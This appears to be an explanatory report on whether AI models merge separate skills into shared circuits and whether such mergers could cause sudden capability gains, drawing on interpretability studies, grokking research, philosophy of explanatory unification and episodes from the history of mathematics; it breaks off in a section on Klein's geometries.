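# Sudden capability gains from the merging of separate skills in AI models

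## The claim and the terms it depends on

A neural network that learns many tasks can solve each one with a separate internal method, or it can solve several with the same method. Some AI researchers suspect that a network may begin with separate methods and later in training replace them with one shared structure that handles all the tasks. This replacement is a unification, or merger. The claim is that a merger can suddenly make a model better and give it abilities that none of the separate methods provided. If that happens in large models, a developer who tested a model last month could have a poor idea of what it can do today.

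A network might learn to answer calendar questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and "What day is five days after Wednesday?" It could memorise all 144 month answers (twelve months with offsets of one to twelve) and all 49 weekday answers (seven days with offsets of one to seven). Or it could answer both kinds with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit. August is month eight, eight plus six is fourteen, and subtracting twelve gives month two, February. Weekdays work the same way with seven in place of twelve. A network with a shared adder would need only a short list of names and numbers for each calendar, and it could handle the hours of the clock with one more list. Most of the interest in mergers comes from this ability to extend an existing skill to a new task.

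At least one real language model works roughly like this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to do ordinary base-10 addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had reported that two openly available models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, lay out days and months on circles in their internal activity, which suggested that a model answers by moving round one circle for months and another for weekdays. The 2026 researchers checked their finding by transplanting internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6+8=", put into a month question, tends to make the model answer February, and activity from "six months after August", put into an unrelated sum, tends to make it answer 14. The transplants from months into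 sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers such as 114 in place of 14.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama as having one calculator in place of several. But the claim about mergers concerns how the model developed, and experiments on a finished model cannot show whether Llama once had several adders and dropped them or had a single one from early on.

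### What happens in training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. A language model runs text through a stack of layers and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights start random. At each training step, the software runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the right ones. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can test just as they would test the finished model.

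A falling loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a network can memorise them. Researchers therefore use held-out tests, which measure performance on cases kept out of training. In this report, a skill is the ability to do one definable kind of task, measured on held-out cases. "Capability" is a looser term for whatever a model can do, measured by its behaviour alone.

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something about its input, such as the circle of months. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as Llama's 28 adding neurons. Two models can have identical capabilities but quite different circuits, so test scores alone can never establish that a merger took place.

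Large models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is relevant to mergers because a general procedure for learning from examples could, in principle, take over many separately learned tasks at once.

### Sudden along which axis

A sudden gain is a rise in ability that is fast compared with what came before. The phrase means little unless the axis along which the rise is measured is named. People in this debate use at least four axes and switch between them without saying so.

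The finest scale on which a gain can be sudden is the number of training steps within one run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small research models with 154 saved checkpoints per run. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs at each size that differed only in their random starting weights, to find when a model could first continue a repeated string. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Runs of the same size gained the ability at widely different times, and some of the small models never did. Larger models gained it earlier on average.

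The number of training tasks is a different axis, which compares separate networks. One network is trained on ten distinct tasks, another on a hundred and another on a thousand, and each is tested on tasks outside its training set. The writer Gwern Branwen's essay *scaling hypothesis* contains an early version of the idea that learning changes as the number of tasks grows. It suggests that networks learn superficial or memorised pieces from small data, but that harder and richer problems can force them into "true learning".

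Model scale, meaning the number of weights and usually the amount of data and computation as well, is the axis that made the topic famous. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recalls a benchmark on which a model with six billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. That looks like a cliff, although the last step is also a thirteenfold increase in size and the one before it only a doubling. Per doubling, the gain goes from about 6 points to about 19, which is a real acceleration but a tamer one. (The choice of scoring rule can sharpen such curves too.)

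The last axis is calendar time across released models, which is what users and forecasters see. Each release changes scale, data and training methods together, so we can infer very little about what caused a jump on this axis.

A skill can appear suddenly during training even when average accuracy rises gradually with model size. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models at each of five sizes, and in every run accuracy on some skill either stays at 0% or jumps to 100% between two checkpoints.

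| Model size (billions of weights) | Runs out of ten that acquire the skill | Average accuracy over the ten runs | Accuracy if the laboratory had made only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 16 | 9 | 90% | 100% |

The score jumps suddenly during training in every successful run, but the average score across runs rises steadily with model size, by 20 points per doubling. A laboratory that trained only one model at each size would have about a one-in-five chance of getting the results in the last column. It would then report a breakthrough between four and eight billion weights, even though the odds of success changed no more there than at any other doubling. If it released one of those models a year, its customers would also see a sudden jump from one year to the next.

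In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) traced sharp breakthroughs across model sizes to continuous changes in how results are distributed over training runs with different random starting points. The pattern held under smooth measures of loss. They did find one abrupt change, in that results can split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures at a particular model size, but that size is well below the one at which most runs succeed.

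### Measuring a jump in years

The standard unit for measuring a sudden gain in calendar time is years of progress at the previous rate. The research group AI Impacts, which studied old technologies for hints about AI, defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend predicted. Its size is the improvement since the last data point divided by the previous yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

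The group calls a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred or more large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, which a point above a noisy or sparse line need not do. By this standard a jump in computer chess ratings in 2007, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sizes at a bit over five years, falls short. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.)

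Whether progress counts as sudden depends heavily on the trend it is compared with and how it is measured. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the tonnage of the largest Royal Navy ships shows eleven discontinuities of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one fits a hyperbola. Nuclear weapons brought a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but the group found no clear progress in energy per dollar. It examined 38 trends chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and 20 had at least one of ten years or more. It treats such figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

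The measure is awkward to apply to mergers for two reasons. First, an ability that no model had before starts from zero, so its first appearance counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and mostly uninteresting, arguing that an important new ability would also raise some broader measure that people were already tracking. Second, AI improves quickly. If scores on a test marked out of 100 have been rising by 20 points a year, even a jump from 0 to 100 equals only five years of progress, so no jump on that test could reach the ten-year threshold. For AI, it makes more sense to state the size of a jump in years than to ask whether it passes a threshold designed for ships and bridges.

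### The argument in five premises

To get from calendar sums to a jump in AI progress, one needs all of the following:

1. Models hold separate solutions to problems that share a structure.
2. Training can replace these with one shared solution.
3. The shared solution gives abilities that the separate ones did not.
4. The replacement is fast.
5. The gain is broad enough to show in measures of the whole model.

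Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. If only the last is false, for instance, models often merge skills abruptly, but their progress looks smooth from the outside.

The case for separate solutions comes mainly from Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), who hypothesise in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training leaves a network's knowledge fractured, with several disconnected mechanisms for what ought to be one concept. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to total three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it answered nine in all three trials. When they asked it to total three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. They take this as clear evidence that the model uses different procedures for different objects. Finding one adder at work inside the model in both cases, with the mistake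 arising before or after the addition, would count against that interpretation. Feucht and colleagues found mistakes arising after the addition in Llama. On month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had computed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of their interventions, but then failed to turn it back into a month.

GPT-4 no longer made the chicken mistake, but that doesn't show that a shared adding procedure had replaced the separate ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model might have unified its procedures, or it might have seen enough examples to answer correctly while the procedures stayed separate. They say "precisely when or how" unification might happen is unknown, and they expect it would probably take a lot of data or computation, if it is possible at all. Checkpoints could provide evidence against replacement if they showed that the shared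 circuit was there from the beginning, with nothing to replace, or that the old separate circuits kept working alongside it.

The function y = |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number, is a simple example of how a shared solution can do more. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) observe that most simple networks trained on a limited interval fail to extend the function outside it in any systematic way, while a network built by hand to encode the symmetry once gets every number right. But unification by itself does not guarantee the right new ability. Lehman and Stanley also note that between −1 and 1 the same data fit a zigzag wave that repeats forever, so a network could unify on the wave and be confidently wrong at x = 3.

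The relevant observation in trained language models is a superadditive ability, one that is much stronger after joint training than separate training on the parts would predict. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes a model trained on two tasks together that could audit other models and was more than twice as accurate as either model trained on a single task. ("Merging" in that title means averaging the weights of finished models, not a merger of skills inside one model.) Two findings would count against the premise. One is that the shared solution uses fewer neurons but scores no better than the separate ones on any held-out case. The other is that the new ability comes from composition, the use of several skills together while each stays separate, since no merger would then be needed to explain it.

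Grokking could explain why a merger would produce a sudden gain. It is a late and rapid rise in accuracy on unseen cases, long after a network has memorised its training cases, and Kumar and colleagues mention it as one way unification might come about. The premise that mergers are sudden fails if shared circuits take over gradually across most of training, with accuracy rising alongside. Even a real jump doesn't support the argument if something else caused it, so the timing needs a causal test. Baherwani and colleagues ran one for their own explanation, which involves attention patterns, meaning which earlier words a model draws on as it predicts the next. They copied the patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, and recovered most of the missing ability. Similar evidence for a merger would be that adding the shared circuit to the earlier checkpoint produces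 the gain early, and disabling it in the later one removes the gain.

Breadth is the hardest of the five to satisfy. If the skill from the invented table were one of fifty averaged into an index, its leap from 0 to 100% would raise the index by two points. For a jump to show up in measures of a whole model, one merger would have to join a large share of what the model does, or many smaller mergers would have to happen close together. Some participants in the long debate over abrupt AI progress expect something like this because they think intelligence comes down to one fairly simple algorithm. Mergers that stayed within families of skills as narrow as calendar sums, or that came at scattered times and averaged out into a smooth line, would count against the premise.

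## What counts as unification inside a model

The number of mergers a researcher counts depends on how they define a merger. Unification requires that a model once had separate solutions for a group of skills, that those solutions are gone, and that a single structure now serves every skill in the group. Four other arrangements can look much the same from outside the model.

In composition, a model that can translate French and can add may solve a French word problem by translating it and then adding, with no change to either skill. Transfer means that learning one skill makes another easier to learn. A network that has mastered addition may need fewer examples to learn subtraction because its weights are a better starting point for training, but it can still end up with unrelated circuits for the two skills.

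Skills that reuse the same part come closer to merging. Llama uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays and plain numbers, but only months need a step that turns 14 back into February. These skills are better described as sharing an adder than as having merged. Most real cases will probably be partial in this way.

A network can also hold two methods in the same weights. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network on a task modulo 97: divide the first number by the second if the second is odd, and subtract the second from the first if it is even. The network learned to answer cases outside its training set, using one set of about 400,000 weights. A single procedure could hardly have done both jobs on its own, because subtraction here wraps round at 97, while division (as a worked example below shows) amounts to a subtraction that wraps round at 96.

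Researchers have three tests for telling these arrangements apart. The simplest is to switch off the part of the model that the skills seem to share and see which skills get worse. If only one does, the part isn't shared. If all of them do, the skills have something in common, though it may only be the circuit that reads digits, or a set of neurons that two different methods both use.

Editing the model is a more revealing test. Suppose a researcher, working only with plain sums, alters the model's adder so that 8 + 6 comes out as 15. If the model uses the same adder for months, "six months after August" should now produce March. If it uses a separate method for months, the answer will still be February, even if both methods use the same neurons.

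Editing a network's internal activity can also show whether the network uses the information that researchers can read from it. The philosopher David Freeborn (2026) illustrates this in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* with the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves. A second, smaller network could then recover the state of the board from the first network's activity, with an error rate as low as 2% per square. This showed that the activity contained the information, but not that the network used it to predict moves. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity to match a different board, and the predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on that board, even when no real game could have reached it.

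Freeborn takes this as strong evidence that the network consults an internal board. *Large Language Models and Emergence* rates the causal evidence as weak and cites a later study in which the supposed board model looked more like a large collection of rules of thumb. Both views could be partly right, because a successful edit shows that a network uses a representation but not how orderly the surrounding computation is.

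The remaining test uses untrained cases. Freeborn trained a network on 60% of the possible sums modulo 113, which left about 5,100 pairs that it could not answer from memory. An ordinary held-out test like this is too easy for detecting mergers, because two separate rules would also pass it. A better test withholds cases from one skill that only the other skill's training covers. For example, researchers could train a model on clock sums with offsets from one to twelve, but on month sums with offsets only up to six, and then ask it which month is nine months after March. A separate month method would have had no training on an offset of nine, while a shared adder would have learned it from the clock sums.

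| Arrangement | Damage to the part in question | Edit made through one skill | Untrained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Harms every skill | Changes the others to match | One skill's training fills gaps in another |
| Composition | Harms one skill and any task that needs it | Leaves the other skill alone | New combinations work |
| Transfer only | Harms one skill | Leaves the other skill alone | Fewer examples needed to learn the second skill |
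| Reuse of one part | Harms every skill | Carries over for that part only | Gaps fill only where that part was what was missing |
| Two methods in the same weights | Harms every skill | No matching change | Each skill depends on its own training |

To show that the skills were once separate and later merged, a researcher also has to repeat these tests on earlier checkpoints and find that the skills broke separately before they broke together.

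### Few patterns, many conclusions

The tests need a standard for what counts as one structure, because any network is trivially a single structure that does everything it does. Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with theories, and the best-known answer comes from Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). Kitcher argues that science explains by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of reasoning. A pattern is a template with blanks, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", plus instructions for filling the blanks (A must be a gene variant, P a trait) and a note of which lines follow from which. A set of patterns unifies better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and restricts more tightly what can go in the blanks and how the argument runs. Kitcher offers no formula for trading these off.

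Stringency matters a great deal for neural networks. The pattern "Find the question in the table and read off the answer" covers every sum anyone could ask, but it would cover a table of wrong answers equally well, so it shouldn't count as unification. Votsis (2015), in *Unification*, recalls an objection by the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert that shows a gap in this condition. Kitcher can exclude the argument "God wants P, and whatever God wants is the case, therefore P", because P could be anything. But if a believer says that God decides only the weather, P is restricted, and the condition no longer excludes the argument. For the same reason, it doesn't exclude a lookup table that holds only sums.

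For Votsis, two parts of a hypothesis are connected if the truth of one changes the probability of the other, or if together they imply some basic fact that neither implies alone. Votsis calls a hypothesis with few such connections "monstrous", after Frankenstein's creature. One example joins three truths: 8497 is not a prime number, the far side of the moon is not flat, and Elizabeth I's coronation fell on a Sunday. Evidence for one of them does not support the other two. The parts of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism do support each other, because visible light and radio waves obey the same equations. Votsis measures unification, roughly, as the share of connected pairs among all the pairs of parts into which a hypothesis can be divided. Repetition does not raise this measure, so two identical adders in different places in a network would be duplicates, not a merger.

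Votsis's sense of "monstrous" doesn't quite fit a network full of memorised answers, though Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) says it fits exactly. Votsis scores the content of a hypothesis, however it is written, so a long list of individual black ravens gets the same score as the single statement that those ravens are black. A complete and correct table of sums would likewise score the same as the rule for adding, because they have the same content. The idea works better when applied to evidence about the network itself. Seeing a network get 17 + 45 right is a reason to expect it to get 60 + 80 right if it uses a rule, but hardly any reason if it has memorised its answers.

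Philosophers have argued over whether Kitcher's standard counts against neural networks in general. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, considers a network that grades breast density in medical scans. Deriving one of its outputs would require listing the weights in all its layers as premises, and this huge list yields conclusions only about breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that such networks have no unifying explanation. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. They add that researchers use the same few methods, such as approximating a network with a decision tree, on many different networks, which is a kind of unification.

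Freeborn considers both sides half right, arguing that typical networks are patchworks but some find simple general structures. But the two sides were disagreeing about how people explain networks, not what the networks contain. A network that had merged its skills perfectly would still have hundreds of thousands of weights to list, and one method of analysis can work on a hundred patchworks. Prasetya accepts that the verdict would change if a smaller set of principles could yield the weights. The circuit that researchers found in networks trained on modular addition partly meets this condition, since one description of it accounts for every answer, though not for every weight.

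### The length of a rule

Description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule plus its exceptions, quantifies "few" and "many". A good rule makes this total much smaller than the number of bits in the raw data. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "Add; if the sum is 113 or more, subtract 113." has 45 characters, so it takes 360 bits at eight bits per character.

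| Way of giving all 12,769 answers | Bits (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Full table | 87,000 |
| Table that lists a + b and b + a only once | 44,000 |
| Rule with 100 exceptions | 2,400 |
| Rule with no exceptions | 360 |

Recording an exception to the rule takes about 20 bits, some 14 to identify the pair and 7 to give its answer, so the rule would remain the shorter description until it failed on more than 4,200 pairs, a third of the table. The half-size table is an example of what Freeborn means by a patchwork that compresses a little. It is shorter because of one local regularity, that order doesn't matter, but it doesn't use the much larger regularity that the rule captures.

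These figures somewhat overstate how compact the rule is, because they leave out the information needed to define "add". A person already knows what it means, but a network has to learn it starting from random weights. The network also stays the same size when it finds the rule. The roughly 400,000 weights in the network that Power and colleagues used would take up 6.4 million bits at 16 bits each, enough to hold the full table more than seventy times. A merger therefore doesn't change a model's size. It reduces how much of the network the answers depend on, which has to be measured with the tests above.

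### A merger by hand

Replacing a table with a rule simplifies a single skill. A small example of merging two skills comes from multiplying the numbers from 1 to 6 modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. For instance, 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves 6. The powers of 3 modulo 7 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then return to 1, so each of the six numbers appears once per cycle.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
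|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which power of 3 it is | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply two powers of the same number, one adds the exponents. So 4 × 5 becomes 4 + 5 = 9. The cycle has length six, so 9 wraps round to 3, and the third power of 3 is 6, the right answer. Every product in the table works like this. Multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 under different names, and anyone who can do the addition needs only the list of names to do the multiplication. (The exponents are logarithms, and the trick is the one that made logarithm tables useful.)

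A model that memorised both operations separately would store 36 sums and 36 products. A model that merged them would store 36 sums and a list of six exponents, which cuts the total from 72 entries to 42, or from about 186 bits to 109. The saving approaches half for larger moduli, because the list of exponents grows much more slowly than the table of products it replaces. Modulo 113, for example, 112 exponents replace 12,544 products.

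Merging tables saves a lot of space, but merging rules may save none if the model already has a good rule for each operation. A rule for multiplying modulo 113 is about as short as the rule for adding. A written-out list of 112 exponents takes about 760 bits, more than both rules together. A model could shorten the list by generating it from the powers of 3, but it would then need another rule.

Merging two skills can let a model work out answers it has not seen. Suppose a model can add modulo 6 and has found that it can multiply powers of 3 modulo 7 by adding their exponents modulo 6. It then sees four products: 3 × 3 = 2, 3 × 2 = 6, 3 × 6 = 4 and 3 × 4 = 5. These give the second, third, fourth and fifth powers of 3, so the remaining number, 1, must be the zeroth power. The model can now work out the other 32 products of the numbers 1 to 6, including 4 × 5, while a model with a separate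 multiplication table would still be missing all of them.

Skills from addition carry over to multiplication too. If the model has learned to halve even numbers, it can find a square root by halving an exponent. For example, 2 is 3² modulo 7, and halving the exponent gives 3¹, so 3 is a square root of 2. Searching the multiplication table would give the same answers, so they were already within reach, but the merged model needs neither the search nor examples of square roots.

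The merger has limits. Zero is not a power of 3, so the 13 products that involve it need an exception. The powers of 2 modulo 7 repeat 1, 2 and 4, which leaves out half the nonzero numbers, so a model could not use 2 as its base. The merger also links multiplication modulo 7 to addition modulo 6, so it doesn't help with addition modulo 7.

Power and colleagues gave each number its own arbitrary symbol. They pointed out that a network therefore cannot distinguish multiplication modulo a prime p (leaving out zero) from addition modulo p − 1, because the two are the same task with the symbols renamed. Subtraction and division are related in the same way, and networks needed to train on about the same share of the possible cases to generalise on each. But a separate network learned each operation, so this is evidence that the tasks are equally hard, not that one network merged them.

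Some researchers regard this kind of economy as the essence of intelligence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell define intelligence as doing "more with less", and quote Henri Poincaré's description of mathematics as "the art of giving the same name to different things". They call a pocket calculator capable but not intelligent, because it contains many efficient procedures but cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one into another. In their view, language models have shown at most capability. Test scores cannot settle this claim, because it concerns what goes on inside the models.

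They also warn against inferring a merger from a jump in accuracy. A program that needs all its parts will fail until the last one is in place and then suddenly work, even though nothing in it has become simpler or more general.

### Whether training pushes towards one method

Freeborn's main thesis is that networks end up with patchworks unless something pushes them towards unification, for three reasons. First, a large network can fit its data in a great many ways, including with a patchwork. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can even memorise random labels. Second, training tends to find patchworks first, because it proceeds by small adjustments, and fixing one region at a time is easier than finding a law that covers many regions. Third, patchworks are stable, because once every training answer is right, the training objective puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.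 A network will therefore unify only under sustained pressure towards simplicity, and only if the domain has a simple regularity that the network can represent. Freeborn adds, more tentatively, that the form of the input may matter. For example, giving every number its own symbol may make the pattern in modular addition easier to find.

Few would dispute that a model can solve a task with a patchwork of local pieces, but it is less clear when a solution counts as a patchwork. Freeborn trained a network of 4,481 weights on points in and around a doughnut shape, and the network built a surface out of small flat pieces. The surface still had exactly one hole, although the training examples contained no explicit information about holes. Freeborn accepts that local pieces can capture a global structure if they fit together coherently.

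Designers can also make a model less likely to learn a patchwork. In another of Freeborn's experiments, one model fitted curves to Tycho Brahe's records of where Mars appeared in the sky. A second had the geometry of elliptical orbits built in, and from the same kind of records it recovered an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the orbit is) of 0.096, close to the modern 0.093. The second model's unity came largely from Kepler's discovery that orbits are elliptical, which Freeborn had built into it.

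Training only sometimes produces patchworks first. Power and colleagues saw the long delay between memorising and generalising mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalise at all. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen cases tended to rise together.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that patchworks are stable, and part of the support for that claim is mistaken. Freeborn cites Power and colleagues when writing that a network trained without weight decay, a rule that penalises large weights, goes on memorising indefinitely. But their best-known run had no weight decay, and the network still generalised. It fitted the half of the division table modulo 97 that it was trained on in under a thousand steps, showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and had nearly all the unseen cases right by about step one million. Power and colleagues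 left out weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin.

Other experiments support Freeborn more, though they show that weight decay strongly helps the change without being strictly required. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes one-layer networks that, with weight decay removed, never generalised and apparently never began to form the general circuit. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports results in line with earlier work that treated weight decay as a main driver of the change. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), whose theory relies on weight decay, reports that the change also happens without it, though more slowly and often only with difficulty.

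Prediction loss can supply some of the pressure towards a general rule, because it can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%. The usual loss rewards confidence, so a network that gives every right answer a probability of 99% can still improve by giving it 99.9%. But the easiest way to become more confident is to scale up all the outputs, which reorganises nothing inside the network. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), such scaling can go on until rounding errors stop learning, and weight decay helps mainly by preventing this. The paper also points to networks that grokked with no penalty on their weights under squared-error loss, which a network cannot keep lowering by inflating its outputs. If this account is right, the prediction loss itself can push a network towards a general rule, and weight decay mostly removes obstacles to learning it.

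It would also mean that weight decay is a poor stand-in for description length. Small weights and short descriptions are different things in any case. Power and colleagues found that pulling the weights towards their random starting values also helped, though less than pulling them towards zero. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

Freeborn's other condition, that there is a regularity to find, is too broad. The regularity must be one that this kind of network can find in the training time available, which is hard to know in advance. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example. The formula is very short, but the networks failed to generalise within 100,000 steps even when trained on 95% of the cases.

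Unlike these small networks, large language models train on a vast stream of text and see much of it only once. Memorising one passage does little to help predict the next, so the prediction loss should favour general rules from the start, at least for common skills. The stability argument is much weaker here because it depends on a small, fixed training set that a network can fit completely.

But the pressure that moves a model from memorised answers to a rule does not necessarily push it to merge two rules into one. If a model has one circuit that always adds correctly and another that always multiplies correctly, merging them would not change its predictions, so it would not lower its prediction loss. Weight decay would favour the merger only if the shared circuit and its list of exponents needed less total weight than the two separate circuits. Otherwise the pressure has to come from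 having too few weights to hold both methods, or too few examples of one skill to learn it without help from the other. Freeborn warns that adding weights alone will not fix fragmentation, since "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork". If scarcity drives merging, extra weights could even prolong fragmentation, because a model with ample weights and examples of both skills would be under little pressure to give up either method.

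## What unification did in the history of mathematics

Poincaré's remark about giving the same name to different things fits much of the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have several times found that two subjects they had studied separately were partly the same, and some of their best-known theorems depend on such a discovery. The link between addition modulo 6 and multiplication modulo 7 is a small example. The larger examples can be dated, so they are evidence of both how much a unification produces and how long the new results take.

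### Curves become equations

Until the 1630s, geometry and algebra had little contact. Geometers studied a circle or a parabola with constructions suited to that curve, while algebraists solved for unknown numbers. René Descartes, in *La Géométrie* (1637), and Pierre de Fermat, in a manuscript from about the same time, joined the two by describing each point with a pair of numbers, its distances along two fixed directions. A curve could then be written as an equation relating the two numbers.

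A circle of radius 5 around the origin has the equation x² + y² = 25. To find where it crosses the line y = x + 1, we can replace y with x + 1 in the circle's equation. This gives x² + (x + 1)² = 25, which simplifies to x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4, and the crossing points are (3, 4) and (−4, −3). The same procedure works for any two curves that have equations, though the final equation may be much harder to solve.

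Some of the gain came at once. In the same book, Descartes used the method on a problem from the Greek mathematician Pappus, about points whose distances from several given lines are in a fixed proportion. Ancient geometers had never solved the general problem.

Another result took two hundred years. The Greeks had also asked how to construct, with only a straightedge and compass, the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that this is impossible. A straightedge draws lines and a compass draws circles, and finding where these cross requires nothing harder than a quadratic equation like the one above. Each step of a construction can therefore introduce at most a new square root. A number built from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots always solves an equation whose degree, in simplest form, is a power of two. If the original cube has side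 1, the doubled cube has side ∛2, which solves x³ = 2. This equation has degree 3 and no simpler form, so the side cannot be constructed.

The same argument shows that no general method exists for cutting an angle into three equal parts with straightedge and compass. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would require solving 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, another cubic that does not factor over the rational numbers.

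It is hard to see how anyone could have proved this inside Greek geometry, because the proof has to exclude every possible construction, however long. Coordinates replaced that endless list of constructions with a fact about the degrees of equations. But Wantzel also needed to know which equations reduce to simpler ones, and much of that knowledge came from Carl Friedrich Gauss's work around 1800.

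### One definition for numbers, shuffles and symmetries

A group is a collection of items with a way of combining any two of them to get another item in the collection. One item must change nothing when combined with any other, and every item must have an opposite that undoes it. Combining three items in order must give the same result whether the first pair or the last pair is combined first. The numbers 1 to 6 form a group under multiplication modulo 7. So do the six rotations that leave a regular hexagon looking the same, and the six ways of rearranging three cards.

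In any mathematical group with six elements, applying the same element six times has no overall effect. The numbers 1 to 6 form such a group if you multiply them and keep only the remainder after division by 7. For example, multiplying six 2s together gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The six possible rearrangements of three cards also form a group, so repeating any one of them six times returns the cards to their original order. A single proof of the rule for groups of any finite size covers both cases. Fermat had already stated the version for numbers in 1640, so in this case the group concept saved effort without adding a new fact about numbers.

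The group concept has roots in the theory of equations, number theory and geometry, and the work on equations produced the most famous new result. The quadratic formula uses arithmetic and a square root, and longer formulas of the same type exist for equations of degree three and four. In 1770 and 1771, Joseph-Louis Lagrange looked for the reason these formulas work and found that it involved rearranging an equation's solutions. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois then used groups to explain why the formulas exist up to degree four but not for degree five.

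There are six ways to rearrange the three solutions of a cubic equation. These rearrangements form a group that breaks down into parts of size 2 and 3, which match the square root and the cube root in the cubic formula. Four solutions have 24 rearrangements, which break down into parts of size 2, 3, 2 and 2. Five solutions have 120, which break down into parts of size 2 and 60, and the part of size 60 breaks down no further. No sequence of roots matches such a part, so the fifth-degree equation has no general formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. Galois's method also works on individual equations and can identify the fifth-degree equations whose solutions can be written this way.

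Galois died in 1832, and his main papers were not published until 1846. In 1854 Arthur Cayley defined a group abstractly, as a set of items of any kind that combine according to certain rules. Few mathematicians took this up. Leopold Kronecker redefined one type of group for use in number theory in 1870, and Walther von Dyck gave the fully modern definition in 1882. One likely reason for the delay is Cayley's own theorem that every finite group has the same structure as a group of rearrangements. Mathematicians who already worked with rearrangements therefore gained no new finite groups from the abstract definition.

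The largest result of the abstract theory, a complete list of the finite groups that break down no further, took far longer. These groups, like the one of size 60, are the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians announced the list in the early 1980s and filled a serious gap in the proof in 2004. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. The company Axiom Math had just used AI to convert it into a form a computer can check.

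### Klein's geometries

By 1872 there were several geometries with no clear relation to each other. Euclidean geometry deals with lengths and angles. Projective geometry, which grew out of perspective drawing, uses neither. In hyperbolic geometry, a line has many parallels through any point not on it. That year, in his Erlangen programme, Felix Klein proposed defining each geometry by a group of transformations. The subject of each geometry is then whatever its transformations leave unchanged.

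Affine geometry, for example, allows stretching and slanting, which change lengths and angles but keep straight lines straight and midpoints at the middle. A median of a triangle is a line that joins a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. In an equilateral triangle, the three medians meet at one point, by symmetry. Stretching and slanting can turn an equilateral triangle into any other triangle, and its medians become the new triangle's medians and still meet. So the medians of every triangle meet at one point.

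The same trick fails for the three lines that bisect a triangle's angles. These lines also always meet at one point, but slanting a triangle changes its angles, so the general case needs another proof. Klein's scheme shows which theorems will carry over from one figure to another and which may not.

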